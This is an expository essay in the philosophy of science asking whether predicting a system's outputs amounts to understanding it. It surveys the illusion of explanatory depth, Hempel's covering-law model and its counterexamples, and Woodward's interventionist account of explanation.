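# Whether being able to predict a system's outputs amounts to understanding it

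## What is it to predict a system, and what is it to understand it?

To predict a system is to say correctly, in advance, what it will do. Philosophers describe understanding in several ways, but most of them equate it with knowing how things are connected, including which features of a system or its surroundings make a difference to what happens. Philosophers of science and epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) have studied how prediction and understanding relate for decades. The question also matters in practice when people must act on a machine's output, as when a military commander approves a plan that software has drawn up.

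In ordinary life, people use prediction to test understanding. A physics teacher who wonders whether a pupil understands pendulums asks what will happen to the swing if someone shortens the string. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, lists three ways people show that they understand something: they control it, anticipate what it will do, or explain it. Control is often impossible, as with planets, and judging an explanation takes someone who already knows the right one. A prediction is easier to check, because whether it comes true doesn't depend on how the person felt when making it.

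### People overrate their own understanding

That last feature matters because asking people whether they understand works badly. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people judge their knowledge of everyday things. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, among them a zipper and a can opener. For four of these they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's account. Ylikoski adds that they rated their original knowledge again at each stage, and that the ratings dropped sharply. Many participants were shocked at how little they knew.

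Psychologists now call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original studies it was much weaker or absent for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta, so it is more specific than a general tendency to overstate one's knowledge. In two of those studies, the drop was about half a standard deviation, according to a later calculation that Gaviria and Corredor used to plan their own research.

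Newer work finds a smaller effect and makes it harder to interpret. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them and rate all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60, a fifth of a standard deviation, but ratings of the other five also fell, from 3.99 to 3.45. In a second experiment, a control group typed a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything, and their ratings fell about half as much as those of people who had given an explanation. So part of the drop comes from answering the same question twice, and some of the rest looks like a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap in knowledge, which was Rozenblit and Keil's interpretation. Self-report is still unreliable, because if trying to explain a helicopter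 lowers someone's rating for zippers, that rating never tracked their knowledge of zippers very closely.

Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. The half who saw a picture of each device whole gave an average rating of 5.37 out of 7, compared with 4.22 for the half who saw it opened up or taken apart. Zemla and Corral conclude that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone who can operate a stapler can also predict what it will do, so everyday success at predicting may be part of what persuades people they understand. That would make prediction less useful as an independent check on their understanding.

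### Predicting outputs, predicting effects

A driver who has used a route-finding program for some months may be able to say which route it will recommend at half past five on a weekday. This is output prediction, which means correctly saying what a system will produce for a given input. The driver may also be able to say how long the recommended route will take. This is effect prediction, which means correctly saying what will happen in the world if someone acts on the output. A person can have either ability without the other. A regular user may know that the program always recommends the ring road but have no idea whether it is quicker, and a traffic engineer who knows to the minute how long the ring road takes may be unable to guess what the program will recommend.

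Predictions of either sort also differ in the range of situations they cover. A driver who has watched the program choose the ring road two hundred times can predict its next choice from that pattern alone. If the city then closes a bridge, the past pattern is no longer a useful guide. To predict the new recommendation, the driver needs either some idea of what the program takes into account or a lot of luck.

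A mistaken reason for a right answer can go unnoticed for a long time if the case never changes. In the 1690s Isaac Newton considered whether a player is most likely to throw at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. He correctly calculated that the answer was six dice. He also gave a reason in words, but *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) points out that this reason was mistaken and would have given wrong answers to slight variants of the problem. The essay counts among scientists' common illusions the belief that one understands a phenomenon because one has a model that predicts it. A reply, *Scientific Misunderstanding*, objects that the essay never clearly defines an "illusion of understanding" and that its idea of explanation is too narrow. The first objection does little to weaken the dice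 example, because we can see that Newton's reason gives wrong answers to the variants without defining an illusion.

Ylikoski turns the point about new cases into a rough measure of understanding. Other things being equal, a person understands better the wider the range of circumstances they can anticipate, and the more precisely they can do so. He does not equate prediction with understanding, because other things are not always equal.

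### What there is to understand

The driver could understand how the navigation program works, including what data it uses and how it weighs distance against delay. The driver could understand one output, such as why the program recommended the ring road this evening. Or the driver could understand the traffic itself, which the output is about. People switch between these meanings without noticing, because "I see why it's sending me this way" can refer to any of them.

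The philosopher John Greco, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, the thing that represents the object to us. A driver who glances at a fuel gauge uses it as a vehicle to learn about the fuel. The gauge can also be an object of study, and a mechanic who takes it apart may understand how it works without knowing how much fuel is in the tank. Similarly, good output prediction is primarily a sign of some understanding of the program, and good effect prediction a sign of some understanding of the traffic. Whether either kind of prediction also shows understanding of the other system depends on how accurately the program represents the traffic, which has to be checked separately.

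Philosophers also distinguish forms of understanding. One is understanding why, which means understanding the reason for a particular fact or event. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, uses the case of a woman in a coffee shop whose knee knocks the table and spills her coffee. An onlooker who understands why the coffee spilled can identify the knock as the cause, and can also say whether the coffee would have spilled if the knock had been harder or had not happened. Someone who only heard from a reliable witness that the knock caused the spill knows the cause but might be unable to answer those questions. The onlooker also sees how the spill depended on the knock, which many philosophers call "grasping" the dependence. Dependence is the relation in which one thing is as it is because of another, and cause and effect is the main example.

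Understanding a subject matter, such as the New York subway, Congress or hydrodynamics, is broader, and is usually called objectual understanding. *Understanding in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts it with the case of a student who has memorised many facts from a textbook but understands little because the facts do not connect. The epistemologists Jonathan Kvanvig and Duncan Pritchard treat understanding why and understanding a subject as different kinds of thing. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, thinks they differ only in degree. On his view, the person who understands the House of Representatives has a larger map of dependences than the person who understands the spill, but the same sort of map. Grimm's view seems more useful for the driver's case, where understanding this evening's recommendation means having a small part of the map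 that someone who understood the program would have in full.

Neither form requires complete knowledge. Grimm argues that a cook whose eyes water while chopping vegetables understands why by knowing that the onions caused it and the carrots did not, without knowing any chemistry. But understanding, at least understanding why something happened, does require truth. If faulty wiring burned a house down and the owner blames an arsonist, the owner does not understand why it burned, even if the story is coherent. It is less clear whether understanding a whole subject requires truth. Catherine Elgin, an epistemologist, points out that Copernicus's theory advanced understanding beyond Ptolemy's, even though its central claim that the earth moves round the sun in a circle is false. Her critics answer that a false simplification does no harm if the people using it know it is a simplification, as physicists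 know that no real gas obeys the ideal gas law exactly. That defence works less well for Copernicus, who believed the orbits were circular.

### The feeling of understanding

The sense of having understood something, which sometimes comes as a sudden "aha", is distinct from understanding it. Ylikoski, following Keil, compares this sense to a stopping device that signals when people know enough to get on with things, which is useful when complete knowledge would take years. But the experiments with zippers suggest that people can feel they understand something when they don't.

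The Dutch philosopher of science Henk de Regt concludes that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A person can understand something without feeling anything in particular, and bad explanations can produce a strong feeling of understanding, as they do in conspiracy theorists. Some philosophers have gone further and rejected the notion of understanding altogether. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that it was irrelevant to the worth of an explanation and possibly dangerous. De Regt replied in *Making sense of understanding* (2004), defending a notion of understanding that depends on context and purpose and still matters to knowledge.

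Linda Zagzebski dissents, holding that nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand it, which would mean people can tell by introspection whether they understand. Grimm answers that accuracy is part of understanding, and that no amount of reflection will tell the owner of the burned house whether the wiring caused the fire. This seems right, and it means that a person's sincere report of understanding can never establish on its own that they understand.

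Worries about the feeling of understanding also explain why philosophers of science neglected the topic for so long. Carl Hempel, who helped make explanation a respectable subject in the mid-twentieth century, treated an explanation as an argument from laws and circumstances to the event, and dismissed understanding as psychology. He observed that an answer might relieve someone's puzzlement and still be useless to science, which needs testable claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how philosophers returned to the topic. Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that knowledge is also partly psychological, since it involves belief, yet nobody concludes that it is merely subjective. Jaegwon Kim added that people want explanations because they want to understand, so a theory of explanation that leaves out understanding ignores what explanations are for. Around the turn of the twenty-first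 century, epistemologists also took up understanding, for different reasons. Elgin argued that much of what science and art achieve is hard to make sense of as a collection of known facts, and Kvanvig that understanding is worth more than any of its components, while knowledge is not. Once de Regt had separated understanding from the "aha" feeling, philosophers could study it without Hempel's worry that it was only psychology.

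### Three possible answers

One could hold that understanding a system is nothing more than predicting it accurately enough over a wide enough range of cases. Ylikoski comes close to this view when he calls understanding a behavioural concept, an ability that people judge by performance without guessing at what is in anyone's head. But he also counts controlling and explaining as relevant performances, so prediction is only one of several criteria.

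Prediction may instead be evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of infection. Grimm's account suggests this. Someone who grasps how things depend on one another is thereby well placed to predict them, and perhaps to control them, so we would expect them to predict successfully. The strength of this evidence depends on what else could have produced the same success, and habit is a much more likely explanation in familiar cases than in new ones.

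Prediction and understanding may also be independent, so that having one gives little reason to expect the other. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2022) propose five conditions for the best possible understanding of a phenomenon, including truth and intelligibility, and deny that predicting anything new is one of them. Independence also requires cases of prediction without understanding. Shiffrin and colleagues give the example of aircraft wings, where the mathematical models work well but the scientists who build them admit that they cannot fully explain why, though other experts insist that fluid dynamics does explain it. Even if understanding and prediction can each occur without the other, they may not be fully independent. Fever can occur without infection and infection without fever, yet fever is still evidence of infection, so a defender of independence has to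 show that the exceptions are common.

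## Is a good prediction already an explanation?

Ylikoski listed anticipating and explaining as separate ways of showing understanding. They would be much less separate if every sound prediction already contained an explanation of the predicted event, because anyone who predicted a system well could then explain what it had done by repeating the same reasoning afterwards. A famous theory of explanation, published in 1948, has roughly this consequence, and philosophers of science hardly criticised the theory for its first ten years.

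### The covering-law model

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops a little and then rises fast. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. It rises because the heat then reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Some statements in this account describe the circumstances: the tube is glass, it holds mercury, and it is in hot water. The others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Anyone who accepts all of them can deduce that the mercury will fall and then rise.

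Hempel and Oppenheim thought that every complete explanation of this causal kind has the same form:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (statements of the particular conditions)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
Therefore E (a description of the event)

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation of E, the statement describing the event to be explained. E must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws, and the deduction must fail without those laws. The premises must be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation. They must also be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence for the premises, but then an account could be a correct explanation until new evidence came in and stop being one afterward. Philosophers call their theory the covering-law model because, in it, explaining an event means bringing it under a law.

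The same argument can be an explanation or a prediction, depending on when someone gives it. If we deduce from laws and conditions that the mercury drops and then rises, we call the argument an explanation when we already know this happened and a prediction when we don't yet know. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that the difference is merely pragmatic, and that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have been used to predict the event, had someone thought of it in time. Many everyday explanations fail this test. One of their examples is "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed", which isn't enough to predict the accident because plenty of cars with burst tyres stay upright. They regarded such remarks as fragments of explanations.

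*Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (Hempel, 1965) gives a historical case in which the model seems very natural. Galileo was puzzled that a lift pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet. His pupil Torricelli proposed that air has weight and pushes the water up the pipe until the column of water presses down as hard as the air does. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the same laws imply that air can hold up only 34/14 feet of it, a little under two and a half feet. Torricelli tried it and got this result. A few years later Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury column up the Puy de Dôme, and it shortened as he climbed because there was less air above to press on the mercury.

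The same essay separates the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction from the claim that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The 1948 paper had not distinguished them. Together they are known as the symmetry thesis, but they have fared very differently.

### Explanations that could not have predicted

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the claim that every explanation could have been a prediction. His best-known example is paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose infection has gone untreated. When a patient develops paresis, the earlier syphilis seems to be a good explanation. But only about a quarter of people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, according to Salmon's history of the debate, *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, so a doctor who had known only that the patient had untreated syphilis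 should have predicted, wrongly, that he would not get it.

Hempel replied that because paresis is so rare a result of syphilis, syphilis alone does not explain it. Only ticket holders can win the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody would explain a man's winning first prize by pointing out that he had bought a ticket. Hempel used skin cancer to show what a fuller explanation might look like. Strong ultraviolet light gives some people skin cancer but leaves most unharmed. If some people are sensitive to radiation in a way that others are not, then the exposure and the sensitivity together explain the cancer, and anyone who had known of both could have predicted it. Doctors cannot yet make that prediction, because they learn who is sensitive only by seeing who develops cancer. Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing", because the event itself is an indispensable part of the evidence for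 one of the premises.

In other words, he claims only that if someone had known all of an explanation's premises beforehand, they could have predicted the event. He used the same defence against Scriven's example of a bridge that collapses from metal fatigue, where engineers can tell that the fatigue was severe enough only because the bridge fell.

The lottery comparison seems partly right. Untreated syphilis does not explain why this patient developed paresis when three others with the same infection did not. But it does seem to explain why he has paresis and his uninfected brother does not, and Hempel's reply does not allow for that weaker explanation. The appeal to a hidden sensitivity also assumes that one exists. If chance alone determines which infected patients develop paresis, no further fact would have made the prediction possible.

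Salmon's verdict depends on the type of explanation. He thinks no counterexample is possible when the event follows deductively from the premises, because the claim then amounts to the nearly trivial point that the conclusion of a valid argument follows from its premises. But Hempel also recognised statistical explanations, in which the premises only make the event highly probable. Salmon finds the paresis case "quite telling" against the claim when it is applied to these explanations.

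Scriven's other case was evolutionary biology, which he thought could explain what had evolved but not predict what would. Stephen Toulmin similarly argued that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to foretell a new species. Hempel answered by distinguishing the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story only describes what happened, such as when dinosaurs appeared and when they died out. The theory does not explain why the various kinds of dinosaur arose, and it explains their extinction only when biologists add a great deal about climate, habitat and competing species. Hempel argued that if biologists had all that information, they could also predict that extinction was likely. This answer keeps the claim consistent, but it denies that biologists have explained many of the things they believe they have.

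### Predictions that do not explain

The claim that every good prediction could serve as an explanation matters more than its converse to anyone who uses prediction to test understanding, and it is much harder to defend. Sylvain Bromberger's counterexample is a flagpole on level ground in sunshine. If the pole has height *h* and the sun is at an angle *α* above the horizon, the shadow has length *s* = *h* / tan *α*. With the sun at 30 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres. The height of the pole, the position of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines explain why the shadow is that long.

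But the equation works just as well the other way: *h* = *s* tan *α*. Someone who has seen only the shadow can work out that the pole is ten metres high, and so correctly predict what a tape measure will show. This deduction uses the same law and meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements. Yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is ten metres high, since whoever put it up decided its height.

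Hempel himself had discussed a similar case, the simple pendulum. Its period is *t* = 2π√(*l*/*g*), where *l* is its length and *g* the acceleration of free fall, so a pendulum 100 centimetres long takes about two seconds to complete a full swing. We can deduce the period from the length or the length from the period. Hempel admitted that people are much readier to call the first deduction an explanation, and suggested that this is because we can change the length at will and so control the period. He found that reason questionable, because we can also change the pendulum's period at will, "namely, by changing its length". This defence is strange, because the only way he gives to change the period is to change the length first. Bromberger noticed another difference, which is that a motionless pendulum has the same length but no swing to time.

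Woodward suggests in *Explanatory Asymmetries* that explanation may not always run in one direction, but he accepts that in many cases we regard only one of two equally valid deductions as explanatory. The objection to the symmetry thesis needs only one case in which a deduction from laws is an excellent basis for prediction but explains nothing. The flagpole is such a case, because we can deduce its height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall.

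Requiring that the conditions come before the event would not fix Hempel's account. This rule, which Hempel considered and declined to adopt, would exclude another of Salmon's cases, in which an astronomer deduces last night's lunar eclipse from the positions of the earth, sun and moon this morning. But it would not exclude one of Hempel's own examples. A doctor who sees Koplik spots, small whitish spots that appear inside the cheeks early in measles, can predict the fever and the other symptoms. The spots come before the fever, but nobody would say that the patient developed a fever because of them.

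Hempel agreed, but did not think the case decisive. He suggested that we may be reluctant to say the spots explain the measles because we doubt that they are always followed by the disease. Injecting a little of the virus into someone's cheek, for example, might produce the spots without the disease. If so, "Koplik spots are always followed by measles" would not be a law, and an argument that relied on it would not fit the covering-law model.

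That reply gives away more than it saves. We doubt the generalisation precisely because we think the virus causes both the spots and the fever, and so can imagine producing one without the other. The idea about causes comes first, and the doubt about the law follows from it. Nor does the reply help where the regularity is exact, or as near exact as makes no difference. Salmon points out that sailors could tell the tides from the position and phase of the moon long before Newton. They had a reliable regularity and good predictions, and they had no explanation until Newton supplied the causal connection. (A falling barometer and the storm that follows it are the textbook example of the same mistake.)

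A deduction can also include something that makes no difference to the outcome. In another of Salmon's cases, a man regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so we can predict with complete confidence that he won't, even though the pills have nothing to do with it.

Hempel argued at length that explanations are potential predictions, and called that claim sound. He defended the converse, that predictions can serve as explanations, much less than its reputation suggests. He wrote that it was "open to question", and left it open after going through the objections. One objection, from Israel Scheffler and Scriven, was that some good predictions use no laws. A long record of tosses of a bent coin gives a fair idea of how the next thousand will go, but does not explain those later results. Hempel answered that such predictions tacitly rely on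 a statistical law under some theories of probability but not others, and that the dispute was still going on. Elsewhere in the essay he comes close to giving the claim up. He accepts that experimental data can support the conclusion that a chemical slows the growth of cancer without explaining why it does, because explanation, unlike prediction, requires general principles.

### Attempts to rescue the thesis

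Some philosophers thought the critics had misread the thesis. Grünbaum (1962), in *Temporally-Asymmetric Principles, Parity between Explanation and Prediction, and Mechanism Versus Teleology*, distinguished whether we can assert that an event occurs from whether the statement that it occurs follows from the laws and conditions. We often have records of the past and seldom have anything like them of the future, so we can often assert that an event has happened when we could not have asserted beforehand that it would. This difference in our evidence does not affect what follows from the laws and conditions, and Grünbaum held that the thesis concerned only that logical relation. The distinction is a good one, and it answers cases like the collapsed bridge.

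He also denied that predictions from mere indicators show that predicting and explaining differ in the understanding they provide. Presumably he meant that an argument from Koplik spots gives us as little understanding after the fever as before it. If so, he is right, but the thesis then only compares an argument used before an event with the same argument used after it. It no longer implies the interesting claim, that someone who predicts well has an explanation.

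Suchting (1967), in *Deductive Explanation and Prediction Revisited*, tried to restate Hempel's deductive version in a more general form that would escape some of the criticisms. Any restatement that still counts every valid deduction from true laws and conditions as an explanation implies that the length of the shadow explains the height of the flagpole. Adding a condition to rule this out, such as a requirement that the premises mention causes, means that an explanation must meet a requirement that a prediction does not, so the two are no longer symmetric.

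The defence that gives up least is Lee's 1979 dissertation, *A critical analysis of the thesis of the symmetry*. Lee rejects the paresis and evolution cases as counterexamples. He also rejects the barometer case, arguing that critics have not properly understood the explanatory power of "indicator laws", which link a sign to what it indicates. Lee concludes that the symmetry holds, though it takes different forms for deductive and statistical arguments. Hempel's own essay offers a way to answer Lee, because it distinguishes asking why something is so from asking why we should believe that it is so. An indicator law linking spots to fever gives a doctor very good reason to expect a fever, but it does not explain why the patient has one.

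None of these defences saves the claim that a good prediction is already an explanation. But they do show that some of the early objections were misdirected, especially those based only on what people happened to know at the time.

### Explanation as a tool for prediction

By the late 1960s most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis. In the following decades they produced rival theories of explanation, based on causes, mechanisms or the unification of different phenomena, and mostly stopped asking how explanation relates to prediction. Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009) argued that they had rejected too much along with the thesis. It notes that Hempel himself, when he reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, dropped a paragraph saying that explanation matters because of its "potential predictive force".

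Douglas agrees that the thesis is false. She thinks it was too strict because it required an explanation to be able to predict the very event it explains. She asks instead that an explanation help people think of *further* predictions they can test. People need not deduce these predictions from the explanation, and may reach them by analogy or by an informed guess about how a mechanism would behave elsewhere. Torricelli's idea fits this description well. It was valuable because it led people to try mercury and to climb a mountain. They didn't need it to predict that pumps would stop at 34 feet, which they already knew.

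In her account, failed predictions are useful too. When Uranus strayed from the path implied by Newton's laws, astronomers kept the laws, looked for another planet, and found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but this time the laws were wrong. In both cases, astronomers used the explanation of planetary motion to work out where to look for the mistake.

Her proposal also handles Scriven's cases. Doctors could not have predicted from untreated syphilis that a particular patient would develop paresis. But the explanation implies that people who have never had syphilis will not get paresis and that penicillin given in time will prevent it, and doctors can check both. Douglas points out that evolutionary theory yields many predictions about which fossils should lie in rocks of a given age and how similar the genes of different species should be. The theory implies, for example,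 that nobody will find human bones beside those of a *Tyrannosaurus*. Scriven overlooked such predictions about future discoveries because he was looking for predictions of future species.

Scientists should be suspicious of an explanation that yields no new predictions. Douglas's example is Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots. The story gives a cause that would account for the spots if it were true, but it gives us no idea what to expect of any other animal. Yielding new predictions seems a sensible minimum requirement for an explanation, but it can't be much more than that, because a wrong explanation can also yield them. Ptolemy's epicycles, the small circles on which he thought the planets moved, let astronomers predict planetary positions for centuries.

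Successful new predictions are still evidence that a model has captured a real pattern. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, explain one reason with the example of fitting a curve to measurements. A complicated enough formula can fit almost every point, but it will follow the random errors as well as the real pattern and so predict new measurements badly. A curve that does well on new data has probably captured the pattern. Douglas and Magnus also report the philosopher David Harker's view that successful prediction is a fallible sign of explanatory power and adds nothing once we can judge the explanation directly.

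The flagpole shows why successful prediction is a fallible sign of understanding. A person who has learned the real pattern linking poles and shadows will predict new cases without error, even if they believe that the shadow determines the pole's height. The same thing can happen with the route-finding program. Suppose a driver notices that the program switches to the ring road a few minutes after the local radio station reports a jam, and uses the reports to predict the switch correctly for months. The program may be taking its information from the station, or both may depend on the same sensors in the road, with the program slower to react. The driver's predictions would succeed either way, so another year of them would not settle the question. It would help to know whether the program would still switch if someone took the station off the air, which is the sort of question central to theories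 of intervention.

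## What do what-if questions demand beyond prediction?

The driver who has only learned which radio reports go with which recommendations cannot tell whether the route-finding program would still switch to the ring road if someone took the station off the air.

The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation around what-if questions, which philosophers call w-questions for short. These are questions about how an outcome would have differed if certain factors had been different. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) argues that explaining an outcome means answering them.

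His leading example is the electric field around a long straight wire with positive charge spread evenly along it. A physicist divides the wire into tiny segments and treats each one as a point charge *dq*. By Coulomb's law, a segment at distance *s* contributes

d*E* = (1/4πε₀)(d*q*/*s*²)

to the field, where ε₀ is a constant of nature. The parts of these contributions that point along the wire cancel, because every segment on the left has a partner on the right. Adding up what remains gives a field at right angles to the wire, with strength

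*E* = (1/2πε₀)(λ/*r*)

where λ is the charge per unit of length and *r* is the distance from the wire.

This is a deduction from a law, as Hempel required, but Woodward thinks it explains the field because the same reasoning also covers conditions that do not hold. Doubling the charge would double the field, and measuring it twice as far away would halve it. If a charged sphere replaced the wire, the same method would give *E* = (1/4πε₀)(*Q*/*r*²), where *Q* is the total charge, so moving twice as far away would cut the field to a quarter. We also learn that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron, or who built it. The argument about the man who takes birth-control pills gives no such information.

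### What counts as an intervention

What-if questions can be ambiguous. Asked whether there would have been a storm if the barometer had read high, someone might say "probably not, because the pressure would have been high too". That answer works backwards from the reading to its cause. Woodward rules it out by asking what would happen if an intervention changed the reading. An intervention is a change made to one factor from outside that affects the outcome only through that factor. More exactly, an intervention on *X*, made to find out whether *X* affects *Y*, must meet three conditions:

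1. It changes *X*, and the change in *X* is due entirely to the intervention.
2. It changes *Y*, if at all, only by changing *X*.
3. It does not tend to occur together with other causes of *Y*, apart from those on the route from the intervention through *X* to *Y*.

Cutting the power to the whole district would silence the radio station, but it might also shut off the road sensors, which would break the second condition. Silencing the station only in the small hours, when there is never a jam, would break the third, because the empty roads would be enough to explain why the program recommended the usual route. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) describes a gardener who damages a plant by watering it with a high-pressure hose. We could learn little about the effect of water from the plant's poor growth.

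An intervention does not require a person. A lightning strike on the transmitter could serve as well as an engineer's action. Because the definition uses causal terms, it cannot explain causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this, but denies that we must already know whether *X* causes *Y* before we can test it. We do need to know how the intervention works and what else affects *Y*, so we test some causal claims by assuming others.

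### Seeing a low reading and forcing one

A barometer can predict storms well without affecting them. In an invented example, the air pressure is low on 30% of days. The barometer reads low with probability 0.95 when the pressure is low and 0.05 when it is not. A storm follows with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is not. Once we know the pressure, the reading doesn't improve our prediction of a storm.

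Someone who looks at the barometer and sees a low reading can work out the chance of a storm in four steps:

- The probability of low pressure together with a low reading is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285.
- The probability of a low reading without low pressure is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so the total probability of a low reading is 0.285 + 0.035 = 0.32.
- Given a low reading, the probability that the pressure really is low is 0.285 / 0.32, or about 0.89.
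- The probability of a storm is therefore 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1, or about 0.72.

Now suppose someone pushes the needle down without regard to the weather. The reading then depends on the person's finger, so it is no longer evidence about the pressure, which is still low with probability 0.3. The probability of a storm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31, the same as if nobody had touched the barometer or looked at it.

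Forcing the needle up would also leave the probability of a storm at 0.31, although seeing a high reading would lower it to about 0.12. The reading should therefore change our forecast a lot, though it has no effect on the weather. If we could change the pressure itself, lowering it would make the probability of a storm 0.8, and raising it would make it 0.1.

Weather records alone could not tell us this. Woodward points out in *Explanation* that the same statistics could arise if the barometer controlled the pressure and the pressure then brought the storm. In that world, storms would still follow 72% of low readings, but pushing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm from 0.31 to 0.72. An observer could predict storms equally well in either world without knowing which one it was. Salmon proposed in 1971 that explaining something means listing the factors that are statistically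 relevant to it, but he later gave up the proposal because such a list does not establish what causes what.

### Relationships that survive interference

An explanation has to rely on a relationship that still holds when someone intervenes. Woodward calls such a relationship invariant. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, and a change in the weather would not make it false. But putting a penny in the pocket will not turn the penny into a dime, so the generalisation can't explain why any particular coin in the pocket is a dime.

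Invariance has limits and comes in degrees. Suppose that a plant's height *Y* depends on the amounts of water *X*₁ and fertiliser *X*₂ that it receives:

*Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + *U*

where *U* stands for everything else. If this equation describes causes, then giving the plant one more unit of water will make it taller by *a*₁. If the gardener has simply been giving more water to plants that were already tall, the equation may fit the records just as well, but extra water may do nothing. Even a causal equation of this kind will fail if someone floods the plant or heats it to 1,000 degrees. Woodward does not think this stops it from explaining differences in height under ordinary conditions. Coulomb's law also fails, at distances so small that quantum effects matter. He concludes that biologists and economists can explain things without having exceptionless laws, which Hempel's theory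 did not allow.

Hitchcock and Woodward compare the depth of explanations by their range of invariance. Galileo's law of free fall relates the height in metres from which a stone drops to the time in seconds it takes to land: *h* = 4.9*t*². It works for different heights, but not on Mars or for heights that are large compared with the earth's radius. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation include the planet's mass and radius, so they also let us work out how long the same stone would take to fall if the earth were heavier or smaller. Hitchcock and Woodward stress that an explanation is deeper if it covers what would happen to this stone in other conditions, not merely if it applies to more stones.

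Explanatory depth and accuracy sometimes conflict. Some say that old-fashioned institutional economics often describes particular firms and markets more accurately than modern theories of industrial organisation, but explains less about them. Someone who only wanted predictions for familiar cases might reasonably choose the shallower account.

A formula can also give correct answers for a chosen set of cases and still explain nothing. They ask us to imagine replacing Galileo's law with

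*h* + (*h* − *h*₀)(*h* − *h*₁)…(*h* − *hₙ*) = *at*²

where *h*₀ to *hₙ* are particular heights and *a* is the same constant as before. At each of these heights one of the brackets is zero, so the long product vanishes and the formula agrees with Galileo's. At the heights in between it can be badly wrong. An examiner who tested only the listed heights would mark every answer correct. Hitchcock and Woodward compare the formula to a broken watch that is exactly right twice a day. They suggest that an explanatory relationship must hold for every small change around the actual conditions.

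With a system of several parts, we also want to know which parts can change separately. Woodward discusses this using abstract equations, but an invented example may be easier to follow. Two petrol stations face each other, and each sets its price at its own costs plus half its rival's price. If both have costs of 3, both charge 6, because 3 + 6/2 = 6. Solving the two pricing rules for the prices gives a second pair of rules, in which each station's price is four-thirds of its own costs plus two-thirds of its rival's costs. Both pairs give the same prices whatever the costs are, so no record of costs and prices could show which pair describes how the stations really set their prices.

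Now a regulator fixes the first station's price at 8. If the second station responds to its rival's price, it will charge 3 + 8/2 = 7. If it responds only to costs, as in the rewritten rules, it will still charge 6. The two descriptions also differ if the second station stops watching its rival, because only one number in the original rules changes, from a half to zero, but all four in the rewritten rules do. Woodward suggests that each number in a correct causal description stands for a separate mechanism, so someone could in principle change one without changing the others. We can then think of the system as a machine with independently changeable parts, and he regards this as a kind of understanding.

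### Are what-if answers just more predictions?

The what-if answer that the second station will charge 7 is a prediction about what happens after an intervention, and the regulator can check it by fixing the first station's price and waiting. Similarly, 0.72 and 0.31 are both predictions about storms, the first for days when the barometer reads low by itself and the second for days when someone forces it to. Answering what-if questions about a system therefore differs from predicting it partly in requiring a wider range of predictions. Someone who could say what a system would do when left alone and under any intervention would have all the information that Woodward's theory requires.

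Nobody can test every answer to a what-if question. Woodward allows questions about interventions that are physically impossible. Other questions concern a past event, such as whether yesterday's storm would still have come if the pressure had been higher. We can test the same relationship on another day, but we can't rerun yesterday. We trust such answers because the account that supplies them has succeeded in cases we could check.

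A wider range of cases does not always make for a better explanation, either. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet target and pecks. "Because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "because the target was scarlet", since crimson would have worked too. In later work Woodward argued that a good explanation cites a cause with just enough detail to account for its effect. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, replies that Woodward's theory cannot show that "red" is the better explanation, because it puts almost no restriction on what may count as a cause. We can choose to compare only scarlet with cyan, a greenish blue. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan would stop the pecking, so "scarlet rather than cyan" meets the requirement as well as "red" does.

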